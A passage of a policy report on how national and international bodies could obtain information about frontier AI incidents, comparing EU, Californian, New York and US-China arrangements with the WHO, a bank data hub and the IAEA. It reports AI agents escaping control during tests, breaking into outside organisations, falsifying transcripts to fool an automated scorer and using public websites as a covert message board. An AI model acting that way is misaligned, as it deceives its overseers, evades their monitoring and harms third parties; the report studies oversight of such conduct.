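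On 9 October, the Commission's scientific panel held a special meeting about models escaping control. Five days later, Euronews reported that the Office was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic because their agents had broken into outside organisations. *AI must remain under human direction* (Constantin, 2026) reports that both companies had handed over documents voluntarily and that the Office sent formal requests after judging these insufficient. Virkkunen confirmed the requests but did not name the recipients, and The Next Web, which published Constantin's article, did not independently verify the Euronews report.

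Lawyers quoted in the coverage doubt that the Office has the right to ask. The AI Act does not apply to research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and both companies' agents escaped during tests. The Act does cover testing "in real world conditions", but that term describes planned trials outside the laboratory, so applying it to an escaped agent would be a stretch. The lawyers' argument looks strongest for a model that its developer did not intend to sell.

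The Commission has a stronger legal case when it asks about a company's security in general, because a developer that could not contain one model may be protecting its commercial models with the same staff and methods. The August questions fit this approach. But if the courts accept the lawyers' reading, the EU could ask how a developer protects the models it sells but could not demand the transcripts of the most serious incidents of 2026.

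### How close the EU comes to an international inspectorate

The EU is the nearest working example of a supranational body with powers over AI developers. The Commission acts for 27 countries and writes to companies itself, without going through national governments. Its rules apply directly in every member state. The EU's scientific panel can also ask the Commission to obtain information from a developer, whereas the UN's panel has to work from published research. Yoshua Bengio is a member of both panels, so he may be able to put questions to a company through the EU panel that he could not ask through the UN's.

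American developers answer the European Commission's requests because they want European customers. A company willing to give up those customers could largely escape the EU AI Act. A world body would have no market of its own, so its members would have to agree to keep out the products of any developer that refused to answer, or each pass a law requiring developers to answer.

The EU also had an easier political task than a world body would. Its members had already spent decades transferring powers to common institutions, including a court. Apart from France, where Mistral is based, they had few leading developers to protect. The EU's experience is good evidence that a supranational office can question foreign companies, but weaker evidence that the United States or China would let such an office question their own companies.

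### Mandatory incident reports

An authority can only request records about something it already suspects. Incident-reporting laws help uncover other problems by requiring developers to report them, but each law sets a threshold below which developers don't have to report.

In the EU, the reporting threshold is a "serious incident". *AI Incident Reporting Starts Below The Serious Incident Line* (Hennis, 2026) lists four qualifying outcomes: death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of obligations that protect fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. The *Code of Practice* adds a deadline for serious cybersecurity breaches.

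California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, uses a narrower list of "critical safety incidents". It covers harm from a catastrophic risk, meaning roughly more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or a billion dollars of damage. It also covers deaths or injuries after a model escapes control or someone steals or tampers with its weights. A model deceiving its developer to get around controls counts too, if the deception materially increases catastrophic risk and occurs outside a test designed to provoke it. New York's RAISE Act largely follows California's approach but gives companies less time to report incidents.

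| Rules | Main deadline | Recipient | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and *Code of Practice* | 2 to 15 days after the company becomes aware | AI Office | 3% of turnover or €15 million |
| California, SB 53 | 15 days after discovery | Office of Emergency Services | $1 million per violation |
| New York, RAISE Act (from 1 January 2027) | 72 hours | New office in the Department of Financial Services | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

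In Europe, the deadline for reporting a serious incident depends on the harm. A company has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm. It must report even if it only reasonably suspects that its model was the cause, as the Dutch organisation ALLAI notes in its *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025). Signatories must also send updates every four weeks, submit a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident and keep the records for five years, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025), part of an index that rates AI companies on safety. In California, a developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

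California officials said that the Hugging Face attack did not reach the state's threshold for a mandatory report, while OpenAI notified the EU of it, according to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September brief by Zaheed Kara for the AI governance think tank GovAI. The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* reports that Commission officials told reporters that both OpenAI and Anthropic had informed them of their incidents before the incidents became public.

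California's position follows fairly naturally from its law, since nobody died or was injured. The deception clause could arguably apply, because agents falsified their transcripts in a test of hacking rather than of honesty, but it would be hard to show that their attempt to fool an automated scorer materially increased the risk of a catastrophe. SB 53 does not let the office that receives California's reports order an outside investigation, but in August the office's AI science adviser, Michael Chen, called on social media for a "third-party deep dive" into what had gone wrong in training, as MINT Lab's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* recounts.

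Some incidents also fall below the European threshold. On 5 September, OpenAI confirmed a Reuters report that its agents had been using public websites, including a dormant German-language wiki, as a message board. Reuters also reported that OpenAI officials had known for weeks and kept quiet while they dealt with Hugging Face. Hennis finds that the wiki incident fits none of the Act's four outcomes, although he stresses that this is his own reading, not a regulator's. The incident was still important evidence for an overseer because it showed agents finding ways to communicate that their developer had not intended.

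GovAI's brief starts from this problem. The public learned of the recent incidents from independent researchers, government evaluators, the companies that agents broke into and the developers themselves, even though several jurisdictions already had reporting laws. Kara makes seven recommendations:

1. Extend mandatory reporting to near-misses.
2. Cover incidents that models cause during training, evaluation and internal use.
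3. Require independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near-misses.
4. Require more reliable ways of tracing an agent to whoever is responsible for it.
5. Specify which data developers must preserve.
6. Try out "safe harbour" arrangements that encourage companies to report early and candidly.
7. Require developers to plan how they will fix failures, check that they do so, and share the lessons across the industry.

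The second recommendation would probably change the most, because this year's best-known break-ins happened during testing, which the EU's research exemption may cover. The fifth recommendation might have saved the messages OpenAI erased when it replaced a server.

Near-misses are harder to write into law. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) counts any event that caused harm or could have done so as an incident, but notes that there was no agreed definition as of July 2025. A broad definition could cover an agent's failed attempt to run a forbidden command, which may happen many times a day in a large test. A law would have to require totals for the minor cases and full reports on the few that came close to causing harm.

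The safe harbour would encourage companies to report more candidly, because prosecutors could not use the reports against them, but the public might lose a way of holding a careless company to account. The EU offers only modest reassurance. The Commission's position is that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. In *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, act legal compares this to the EU's rules on data breaches but doubts whether it will hold in practice. Lawsuits such as California's against OpenAI can also bring records to light, because American courts can order a company to give the other side relevant documents. That usually takes months or years, and courts often keep the most sensitive material confidential.

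From January 2028, Illinois's SB 315 will require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to commission regular independent audits and publish summaries, MINT Lab reports. These audits examine whether a company follows the law, so they would not replace an investigation of a particular failure.

### Voluntary agreements

Britain's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation rely on agreements because they have no legal power to demand a model or a log. In August 2024 the American institute, then called the AI Safety Institute, signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that gave it access to major new models before and after release. The British government signed legally non-binding memorandums with Anthropic in February 2025 and OpenAI in July 2025. The OpenAI memorandum includes a commitment to develop a programme for sharing technical information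 with the institute. Either institute can ask for whatever it finds useful, but companies face no fine for refusing and no statutory deadline for responding.

Even so, the British institute has sometimes gained access that the EU lacked. In May 2026, it was the only government body that had tested Anthropic's Mythos model directly, according to The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic*. The Commission had met Anthropic four or five times about Mythos without obtaining access, though OpenAI had offered it the GPT-5.5 Cyber model unprompted. Anthropic also offered Mythos to the EU's cybersecurity agency before the EU's powers took effect in August.

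The British institute's expertise probably explains part of its success, since a developer may learn something useful from a good test. Developers also risk less by giving access to the institute than to the Commission, because the institute cannot fine them for what it finds. This advantage could disappear if the institute regularly passed its results to a regulator, or to an international body whose members might act on them.

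The agreements mainly concern finished or nearly finished models. Tests under them can show whether a model can hack into a network, but the agreements do not entitle an institute to the transcripts of an internal test that went wrong. The company also decides which models to offer. This summer Google allowed Singapore's AI Safety Institute to test Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite with questions the institute kept confidential. This is encouraging for smaller countries, but Google had released that model a year earlier as the fastest and cheapest of its series, so the test did not cover the most advanced AI.

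Developers including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI also share information with one another under an agreement of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association. The agreement covers security flaws, attempts to break into or manipulate the developers' models, and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm. The Future of Life Institute found it unclear how the agreement works in practice. An authority could learn a lot from these exchanges, but only companies are parties to the agreement.

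### The White House's reporting process

In October 2026, the Trump administration created a Super Intelligence Force to deal with the risks of advanced AI. According to Hoefer, the Force announced that developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models and quickly repair any harm. At its first formal meeting, it asked Emil Michael, the under secretary of war for research and engineering, to design a process for companies to report breaches, hacks and other incidents to federal officials. The next day, NIST, the NSA and CISA published their guidance on agents that cross their operators' limits.

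The agencies' guidance is voluntary, despite the word "must". Developers may well comply anyway, because the administration has considerable influence over companies that want government contracts and the goodwill of federal officials. The Force's demand is broader than the state laws because it covers incidents in general, including attacks by people who trick a model into misbehaving.

In early November, Hoefer said the government was still building its reporting system. Once the system works, it would give officials information about American developers that no other government has. The War Department's role suggests that officials may treat some of it as national security information.

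### The delay in telling Australia

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent got into non-public files on an Australian government portal for statistics on Medicare, the country's public health insurance. The government learned of this from OpenAI in September, 84 days later. In the meantime, OpenAI notified the EU of the Hugging Face attack and hosted outside investigators at its offices to study that attack.

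Eighty-four days is more than five times California's 15-day limit and 28 times New York's 72-hour limit. But these limits run from when the company discovers an incident or has reason to suspect one, not from the incident itself. Anthropic told the Philadelphia police about the false tip in early October, soon after it noticed what its model had done in July. A 15-day limit would hardly have helped the police, because most of the delay came before Anthropic noticed. Laws that count from discovery may even favour developers that monitor their agents poorly, unless those laws also set a standard for monitoring.

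The European and Californian rules probably did not require any report about the Australian portal, since the break-in is not known to have caused a death, a disrupted service or serious damage. Even after a more serious break-in, OpenAI would only have had to inform the AI Office in Brussels or the emergency office in California. Both laws direct reports to the authority that supervises the developer, and neither requires the developer to tell the country whose computers its agent entered.

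## How information passes from national authorities to an international body

An international body that relies on national authorities receives only what they can obtain, may lawfully pass on and choose to send. It usually cannot tell what it has not received. Information can fail to reach it even when everyone acts in good faith, because legislators write reporting laws for their own officials and seldom think of recipients abroad.

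### One incident report and three filters

Suppose an international body had existed when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, and that the EU, California and the US government had all promised to report serious incidents to it.

The first limit on what national authorities can pass on is what they can obtain. OpenAI notified the EU's AI Office of the attack but did not have to notify California, whose officials considered it below the state's threshold. The federal agencies did not publish their voluntary guidance on such reports until October. The international body would therefore have depended mainly on the AI Office, which probably knew much less than the outside investigators did after their third visit, because a company has to send its first report before it understands what happened.

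Next, the Office would have needed legal permission to pass the report on. Article 78 of the EU's AI Act requires officials to protect trade secrets and other confidential information, but lets the Commission exchange it with regulators in non-EU countries that have signed a suitable confidentiality arrangement. An international body is not a regulator in another country, so the Commission would probably need a new legal basis to send it the confidential parts. California's SB 53 lets officials pass reports to the governor, the legislature, other state agencies and the federal government, but not to anyone abroad. From 2027 the state will publish a yearly summary without company names, which the international body could read.

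Finally, the Office would have had to be willing to send the report. By October it was reportedly investigating OpenAI, and a regulator with an open case has good reason to keep its evidence confidential. It might also fear that companies would write less candidly if they expected it to share their reports. Other governments could have worse reasons for withholding a report, such as protecting an important company or keeping a newly discovered security flaw for their own hackers to use.

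| Authority | Did it have to receive a report of the attack? | Whom may it tell? |
|---|---|---|
| EU's AI Office | OpenAI notified it, though the legal duty is disputed | Regulators in countries with a confidentiality arrangement |
| California's Office of Emergency Services | No, the attack was below the threshold | State bodies and the federal government |
| NIST and the NSA | No, reporting is voluntary | The guidance has no provision for recipients abroad |

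Losses at the three filters compound. If authorities learn of 60% of serious incidents, are allowed to pass on 70% of those and choose to send 80% of what remains, the international body hears of only 34%. These percentages are invented for illustration. The body couldn't estimate the total by multiplying its reports by three, because the missing incidents would not be a random sample. Governments would be most likely to withhold those with military or political importance.

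A second route is a report from the country whose computers an agent enters, if that country notices the break-in. If the two routes were independent, the same invented percentages would give the body a 56% chance of hearing of an incident, up from 34%. In practice the routes often depend on each other. Australia, for example, could not have reported the break-in at its health-statistics portal before September, because it learned of the break-in from OpenAI.

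### The channel between Washington and Beijing

The United States and China have agreed to alert each other to serious AI incidents without going through an international body. The White House announced this on 25 September, after Xi Jinping's state visit, as part of a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that was to meet again by November. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough to report and what each side would tell the other.

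A week later, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent still described the notification process as something he planned to propose. *U.S. to propose emergency AI notification system with China* (Brown, 2026) reports that he told *The Axios Show* his talks with Vice Premier He Lifeng had covered uncontrolled AI agents and attacks by non-state groups using AI. He also mentioned an incident in which the Chinese model Kimi had sent sensitive Chinese data to Anthropic, and thought it had helped convince Beijing of how powerful such models are.

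The Kimi case is a good test of the channel because an American company received the Chinese data. For China to get a warning through the channel, Anthropic would have to notice the data and tell the US government, which would then have to decide to tell China. No federal law specifically requires Anthropic to report the data, and telling China would be awkward if American intelligence agencies were interested in it.

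Bessent gave a fuller account on 10 November. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he said the two governments had agreed to set up a direct channel for serious incidents. He also expected them to exchange good practices for testing advanced models before release. EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026) notes that he gave no start date and did not explain how either side would handle an alert.

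Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for closer communication on AI to prevent safety risks, according to The Straits Times' *China's Xi says US should do 'right thing' on Taiwan* (2026), and the Chinese account quoted in NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War* records a pledge of greater cooperation. Bessent said the two leaders had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI (Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026)). None of these accounts reports that the alert channel has opened. Trump said that safety measures "at least on a minimal basis" would be positive. When a reporter asked what that meant, he answered that he and Xi had not discussed definitions, according to iDNES.cz's *Americký prezident Donald Trump se svým čínským protějškem Si Ťin-pchingem hovořil*. An alert channel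 needs definitions before almost anything else, because each side has to know when failing to send an alert would break the agreement.

### What the two governments could put into the channel

In the Project Syndicate article *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA*, Lizzi Lee and Simon Hedlin argue that neither government could use the AI safety channel properly if it opened tomorrow, because neither now receives the necessary information from its own companies. Lee studies the Chinese economy at the Asia Society, and Hedlin is an AI policy researcher who used to work at GovAI.

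In the United States, bills that would require incident reports have stalled in Congress. The White House Accord, which six technology companies signed in September, commits them to finding and fixing safety problems but not to reporting them to a regulator, and it sets no deadlines. The administration's Super Intelligence Force is not a regulator, so someone else would have to make its recommendations enforceable. The main federal testing centre has a budget of $15 million a year, compared with nearly $90 million for Britain's AI Security Institute, although American developers released 59 notable models last year and British developers released one.

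In their view, China has the opposite problem, because an official might have the authority to obtain a company's log but no one who could interpret it. The government has wide powers over technology companies, and its internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, recently began to require safety tests and protection against loss of control. But several ministries and agencies share supervision, and no specialised testing centre brings their work together. Many of the best technical experts work at private research institutes, which cannot demand access to a company's most advanced model or inspect its internal records.

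Lee and Hedlin want the US government to make its testing policy public and binding. They also want an industry body or government agency to choose and pay companies' outside auditors, so that the auditors don't depend on the companies they examine. They want China to divide the work more clearly, with the Cyberspace Administration setting the reporting rules and technical bodies developing the tests.

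A channel between the American and Chinese governments could carry some useful messages despite the existing legal gaps. OpenAI and Anthropic have voluntarily told governments about several incidents, and American officials have a lot of informal influence over both companies. China's general rules on cybersecurity incidents, in force since November 2025, already give most network operators only a few hours to report a serious one. These sources would probably give either government enough information to send a warning such as "an agent from one of our companies has entered your network, and here is how to block it". However, neither government could conclude from a lack of messages that nothing had happened on the other side.

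### A narrow dialogue that meets regularly

*Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, a report by Godek and Elmgren for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, proposes a permanent dialogue to settle the missing definitions. The two countries would agree on terms and categories for AI risks and incidents, routinely exchange information about them, set up notification procedures, and review incidents together afterwards. A coordinating group would oversee smaller groups of technical officials, industry representatives and cybersecurity specialists. The countries would introduce these in phases and leave military AI in the physical world to their existing defence channels.

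The model is the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement of 1998, under which American and Chinese officers meet to discuss how to prevent accidents at sea and in the air. Godek and Elmgren conclude from such arrangements that the two countries can keep a dialogue going if they meet regularly, keep to a narrow subject and both get something useful from it. Regular meetings especially help an alert system, because officials who already know one another and have agreed on a form need less time to work out what a message means.

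The same precedent shows how easily politics can interrupt a dialogue. China cancelled the maritime meetings in August 2022, after the Speaker of the US House of Representatives visited Taiwan, and the two sides resumed them only in April 2024. When the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defence minister refused a call from his American counterpart. An AI channel could fail in the same way during a crisis, when both sides most needed it. The two governments could reduce the risk by leaving alerts to technical staff who keep working when ministers stop talking, as computer emergency teams in rival countries sometimes do.

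In *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, Sheehan (2026) expects less from such talks and would treat a binding agreement as a bonus. Under what he calls "AI safety in parallel", each country reduces risks for its own reasons and shares selected information about threats and tests. He argues that dialogue often shows whether the other side has thought seriously about a danger, though he does not think American officials should take a Chinese colleague's word that Beijing takes it seriously. Without any information, he argues, each side will assume the other is neglecting safety to win the race.

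Officials would also have to withhold some test methods. Sheehan warns that testing for a dangerous ability can be close to learning how to build it. He would share a technique, even with an adversary, if it made a model 25% safer and 2% more capable. This rule is sensible, but officials would rarely have such clear numbers.

The arrangement does not require the US or Chinese government to inform anyone else. An international body would learn of an alert only if one of them reported it, and both might prefer not to. The body could at least ask how often they had used the channel and how long replies had taken, since these figures would reveal little about any particular incident.

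### The Paris Call

More countries joined the declaration that Emmanuel Macron hosted in Paris on 9 November, but it promises less about alerts than the American-Chinese agreement. In the version published on Government.nl, *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), policymakers, researchers and developers commit themselves to "information sharing, reporting and early warning systems". They want to classify incidents in the same way and share timely information about serious cyber incidents, losses of control and early signs of serious harm. The information could pass between companies, between governments, or between companies and governments.

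The declaration's wording is much weaker on practical steps. The signatories "recognize the value" of strengthening existing reporting arrangements. They promise to explore whether a cooperation mechanism would help and what it might cover, so no office yet exists to receive reports. The text sets no deadline for an alert and does not define a serious incident. BetaKit reports that it is unclear how anyone will enforce the commitments, and the French safety group CeSIA said the declaration lacks teeth (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*).

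The signatories also agree to create a public repository, which would hold the non-sensitive results of model evaluations in a standard format, and perhaps testing tools and risk assessments. The scientists' letter of October called for something different, a public registry of incidents. Those who publish the results would presumably also decide which of them are sensitive, so they might be most likely to withhold the worrying ones.

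The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six governments, Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway, and remains open to new signatures. The Dutch version also lists Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone. Both lists include OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI, Hugging Face, Cohere, Black Forest Labs, Domyn and Synthesia, but only the Canadian one includes the Japanese company Sakana AI. The Dutch version and the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) include verification among the areas that urgently need results, while the Canadian version does not. This difference has little practical effect because no version specifies who would verify anything.

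The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign the declaration. Bessent and representatives of the UN took part in the discussion, according to ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas* (2026). Two leading American developers have therefore made promises that their government has not. If OpenAI took the declaration seriously, it could warn France or Canada directly, without going through Washington. The governments also promised confidential channels for whistleblowers, which could bring in information that a company had decided not to report. Both routes would matter more to an international body than the repository, though they depend on the company's goodwill and on employees brave enough to come forward.

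### What the AI institutes have shared in joint tests

The Paris signatories want the International Network of government AI institutes to help make test results comparable. The Network has some experience with this from three joint exercises in 2024 and 2025.

American, British and Singaporean specialists ran the first joint testing exercise for national AI safety institutes in November 2024. They tested Llama 3.1 405B, whose weights Meta had already published, on general knowledge, several languages and its tendency to invent facts when answering from a given text. They found that small differences in how each institute ran a test could change the result. In the second exercise, which Singapore led, institutes tested two open-weight models in ten languages, including Farsi, Kiswahili and Telugu. They translated more than 6,000 prompts about privacy, crime, intellectual property and attempts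 to get around a model's safeguards, and had both people and an AI model grade the answers.

The third exercise, in 2025, tested AI agents. Singapore led tests on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and Britain led tests on hacking. The institutes used tasks from public tests and included some models whose weights were not public. They focused more on problems of method, such as how a test's settings affect an agent's score, than on what the models could do.

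In these exercises the institutes shared prompts, translations, grading rules and scores. This work is necessary because an international body that receives one result from Japan and another from Kenya needs to know whether the two are comparable. The exercises did not cover unreleased models, developers' internal transcripts or incident reports, and they did not give other members the confidential results that British and American testers obtain under their agreements with the labs. The institutes avoided most of the legal and political difficulty by working with material that nobody needed permission to share. The United States, where most of the leading developers are, was not named as a participant in the second and third exercises.

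### How the World Health Organization uses unofficial reports

For decades, governments have often concealed outbreaks from the World Health Organization (WHO) to protect trade and tourism. In February 2003, WHO's Beijing office received an email about a strange and deadly disease in Guangdong province. The office asked China's health ministry about it, and the ministry reported 305 cases and five deaths the next day. The disease, later named SARS, had been spreading there since November.

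States revised the International Health Regulations in 2005 partly because of this experience. The Regulations bind nearly every country. A government must notify the WHO within 24 hours of assessing an event if it answers yes to at least two of four questions:

1. Is the effect on public health serious?
2. Is the event unusual or unexpected?
3. Is there a significant risk of international spread?
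4. Is there a significant risk that other countries will restrict travel or trade?

Article 9 lets the WHO use reports from other sources, such as the news media, doctors or other governments. The WHO assesses these reports and must try to verify them with the country concerned before acting on them. It normally tells member states where a report came from, but may protect the source when it has good reason. Under the same article, governments should report evidence of a health risk outside their own territory, for example when an infected traveller arrives.

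Under Article 10, a country that receives such a question must acknowledge it and provide whatever information it has within 24 hours. The WHO then offers to help assess the danger. If the country declines, the WHO may share what it knows with other governments when the risk is great enough. The WHO cannot fine the country or enter it without consent.

The WHO used these rules at the start of the COVID-19 pandemic. On 31 December 2019, its staff found a statement about pneumonia cases on the Wuhan health authority's website, and its software for searching public sources picked up another report. The WHO asked China for information on 1 January, and China described 44 cases on 3 January, after the deadline. A Chinese laboratory had sequenced the virus by 2 January, but scientists abroad could not see the sequence until 11 January. The WHO got an answer within days, but it couldn't make China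 hand over the most valuable data.

An AI body could copy this procedure without inspectors. It might hear from a journalist, an employee or a hacked company that a developer's agents had escaped, and then ask the developer's government to confirm or deny the report within a day. The government could no longer keep the matter quiet by doing nothing, because the body could tell other members that it had asked and received no reply.

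The four questions would also need little adaptation. The break-in at the Australian portal probably fell outside the European and Californian reporting laws, but it was unexpected and crossed a border, and answering yes to those two questions would have been enough to require a report. Such a rule would cover many more near-misses than a list of severe harms, although the body would have to define "unexpected" for systems that routinely behave in surprising ways.

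The comparison with the WHO has limits. An outbreak sends people to hospitals, where doctors outside the government's control can see them, and other countries can test travellers. An incident inside an AI company may leave traces only in the company's logs, so an AI body might never hear the rumour that starts the procedure. A health ministry can send its own staff to a hospital, whereas an American official who received the body's question would have to ask a company that may not be obliged to answer. The United States, the WHO's most powerful member, left in January 2026 after a year's notice, and an AI body would have to persuade the same government to join.

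### How bank supervisors pool confidential data

When the investment bank Lehman Brothers collapsed in 2008, supervisors could not quickly work out which other banks would lose money. Each authority knew much about its own banks, but nobody could combine the information. The G20 countries responded with a plan to fill such gaps, and in 2013 the International Data Hub opened at the Bank for International Settlements, an organisation in Basel that central banks own.

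The Hub covers the roughly thirty largest international banks. Each bank fills in a common form for its home supervisor, listing the institutions to which it has lent the most. Later versions of the form added the institutions from which it borrows and a breakdown of its business by country, currency and type of customer. The supervisor checks the form and sends it to Basel. Staff there combine the data, look for errors and return reports to the supervisors that contributed. If a figure looks wrong, they ask the supervisor, which then asks the bank.

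A written agreement between the authorities determines who may see the data and for what purpose. A group of the contributing authorities oversees the Hub. A supervisor gains access by supplying comparable data on its own banks. International organisations such as the International Monetary Fund receive much less detail.

Pooling can reveal risks that no national authority would see alone. Suppose three banks in three countries have each lent €4 billion to the same company. None of the loans alarms the bank's own supervisor, but the combined report shows €12 billion at risk if the company fails. An AI hub could do the same for the earlier training run split over four sites, if each site were in a different country. Each national authority would see only a job below the EU's threshold, but the hub could add up all four.

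Someone would still have to recognise that the four jobs belonged to the same training run. Banks and companies have a standard 20-character code, so the Hub can tell that three differently spelled names refer to one borrower. Training runs have no such code, so authorities would have to ask developers to give every large run an identifier and use it at every site. An inspector would then have to check that a developer had not given one run two identifiers.

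The Hub is a better model than the WHO for routine information, such as chip counts, large training runs and recurring types of incident. It covers a similar number of companies, and its member authorities exchange data without giving the international staff a right to question a bank. But when the Hub began, supervisors could already demand these figures from their banks and had worked together in Basel since the 1970s, and accountants had long agreed on what counts as a loan. An AI hub that opened today would receive thorough information from the few authorities with legal powers, and from the others only what companies had volunteered.

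The rule that members must give data to receive it would also work less well for AI than for banking. Large banks have their headquarters in about a dozen countries, so many supervisors have something to trade, while most leading AI developers are in the United States and China. If the hub collected only what a developer's home authority knows, other countries would have little to offer, but they would have more if it also collected records from the countries that host data centres. A government in the Gulf or South-East Asia, for example, could count the chips that an American or Chinese company uses on its territory, which the US and Chinese governments might not know.

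## How international bodies receive and test national intelligence

Intelligence agencies sometimes know things about a foreign AI project that its developer and government would not report. They intercept messages, recruit employees and photograph sites from space. If an agency learned that a company abroad was training an undeclared model, the agency's government could tell an international body. The body would have to decide whether to believe a government that might be mistaken, might want to harm a rival, and would probably refuse to explain how it knew.

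The IAEA has faced this problem since 1991. It uses the term "third-party information" for anything that a state, organisation or individual volunteers about another state. This includes secrets from intelligence agencies and ordinary business news, such as a report that a company refused to sell someone nuclear equipment. When member states asked how the agency used such material, its Director General replied in the *Supplementary Document to the Report on The Conceptualization and Development of Safeguards* (2014).

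The agency describes third-party information as a very small part of what it holds. States send it about 700,000 accounting entries and about 150 reports of refused purchases a year, and it gives no figure for intelligence. But a few intelligence reports can have a large effect. Maslov and Ustinov (2020), Russian diplomats in Vienna writing in a personal capacity, claim in *IAEA Verification Activities* that third-party information was behind almost every decision by the agency's Board of Governors that a state had broken its safeguards agreement. They count six such states: Iraq, Romania, North Korea, Libya, Iran and Syria. The claim is somewhat exaggerated, because Romania and Libya admitted their own violations, but outsiders' information mattered a great deal in the other four cases.

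### The right to use intelligence

Until 1991, inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) mainly checked the nuclear material that states had declared. After the Gulf War they discovered that Iraq had hidden a large weapons programme, and they found much of it only because other governments told them where to look. In December 1991 Hans Blix, the IAEA's Director General, told its Board that an agency that relied on officials in Baghdad would have been a "paper tiger". He wanted the IAEA to accept information from any source, including intelligence agencies. Two specialists who reported directly to him would assess it, and the IAEA could begin by asking the accused state for an explanation.

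Western governments agreed, but the Group of 77, a bloc of developing countries, objected. According to Maslov and Ustinov, its members feared that the agency would become like Interpol and depend on tips from national intelligence services. In February 1992 the Board compromised. It reaffirmed that the agency could seek additional information and visit additional places, but did not adopt Blix's proposal to call on all members to report what they knew. According to a 1992 IAEA conference record, the Board also confirmed that the agency could conduct special inspections wherever there were signs of undeclared nuclear activity.

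Two older texts provide the legal basis for the IAEA's use of national intelligence. Article VIII of the agency's Statute asks members to share information they judge helpful, so governments may withhold intelligence. The standard safeguards agreement lets the agency request a special inspection when the information it has, including the state's own explanations, is inadequate. Intelligence can therefore give the agency a reason to request access, but the accused state's obligation to grant it comes from that state's own safeguards agreement. Without similar commitments from states, an AI body that received intelligence could only write to the accused state.

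### From a tip to a report

A government might have satellite photographs of lorries at a building that another state has never declared and that analysts suspect contains nuclear material. Governments usually give such intelligence to a special assistant in the IAEA Director General's office or to the head of the safeguards department, on paper or electronically, or they invite officials to a closed briefing at their embassy. This account comes from two former IAEA officials, Tariq Rauf and Robert Kelley, whom Peter Jenkins, a former British ambassador to the agency, quotes in *IAEA Intelligence Acquisition Practices*.

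The agency may not get the original satellite photograph. Hibbs (2012) explains in *Intel Inside* that governments degrade such evidence before sharing it, which makes it harder to authenticate. Blurring the picture hides how good the satellite's camera is, but it can also hide signs of forgery.

IAEA staff then judge whether the source is credible, whether the technical details make sense and whether the matter concerns nuclear safeguards. They can check whether officials named in a document held their stated posts at the time and whether its measurements are physically possible. The agency acknowledges that some third-party information has turned out to be accurate and some has lacked credibility.

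A group of specialists follows each country and compares new material with everything the agency already knows about it. They might look for the building in the state's declarations, check whether the state's uranium imports and stocks agree, and review earlier inspection results. The agency had contracts with about 20 commercial satellite companies in 2014, so it could also buy its own photograph of the building. Buying a photograph is probably the most useful response to a tip, because the agency can show it to anyone.

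If the suspicion remains, the IAEA always begins by contacting the state concerned. It may ask for an explanation by letter and then request a visit, during which inspectors can wipe surfaces to check for traces of uranium or plutonium. The agency says that most concerns end at this stage. The IAEA's *Information collection and evaluation* adds that the agency uses such information only after validating it and comparing it with other evidence.

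If a serious question remains, the Director General reports it to the Board, which has 35 member states. The Board can demand cooperation, decide that the state has broken its agreement and refer the matter to the UN Security Council. The Board may not see the original intelligence, and Rauf and Kelley complain that there is no established procedure for sharing it with the Board or the accused state.

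### North Korea's missing plutonium

North Korea's safeguards agreement took effect in April 1992. The next month, the government declared that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium on a single occasion in 1990. Inspectors took samples of the plutonium and the waste, and wiped dust from surfaces in the plant. Some plutonium slowly decays into the element americium, so chemists can estimate when someone last purified it. The results suggested that North Korea had separated plutonium several times, and the plutonium did not match the waste that supposedly came from the same work.

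The inspectors had found a contradiction on their own but did not know where to look for an explanation. American satellite photographs showed that North Korea had tried to disguise two sites that appeared to hold nuclear waste. Samples from the sites could have shown how much plutonium the country had made. In February 1993 Blix requested a special inspection, North Korea refused, and the agency showed the photographs to the Board in a closed session. The Board called for access. On 12 March North Korea announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and on 1 April the Board found the country in breach of its agreement and reported it to the Security Council.

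The inspectors never got into the two sites, so the agency could not establish whether North Korea's undeclared plutonium in 1992 had amounted to grams or kilograms. In an October 1994 deal with the United States, North Korea froze its plutonium production and postponed the inspections that would have settled the question. The deal collapsed several years later, and North Korea tested a nuclear weapon in 2006.

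The evidence was convincing because chemical analysis and satellite photographs are unlikely to be wrong in the same way. But it only gave the agency grounds to ask for access, and North Korea was willing to face serious consequences for refusing.

### Iran's alleged weapons studies and the stolen archive

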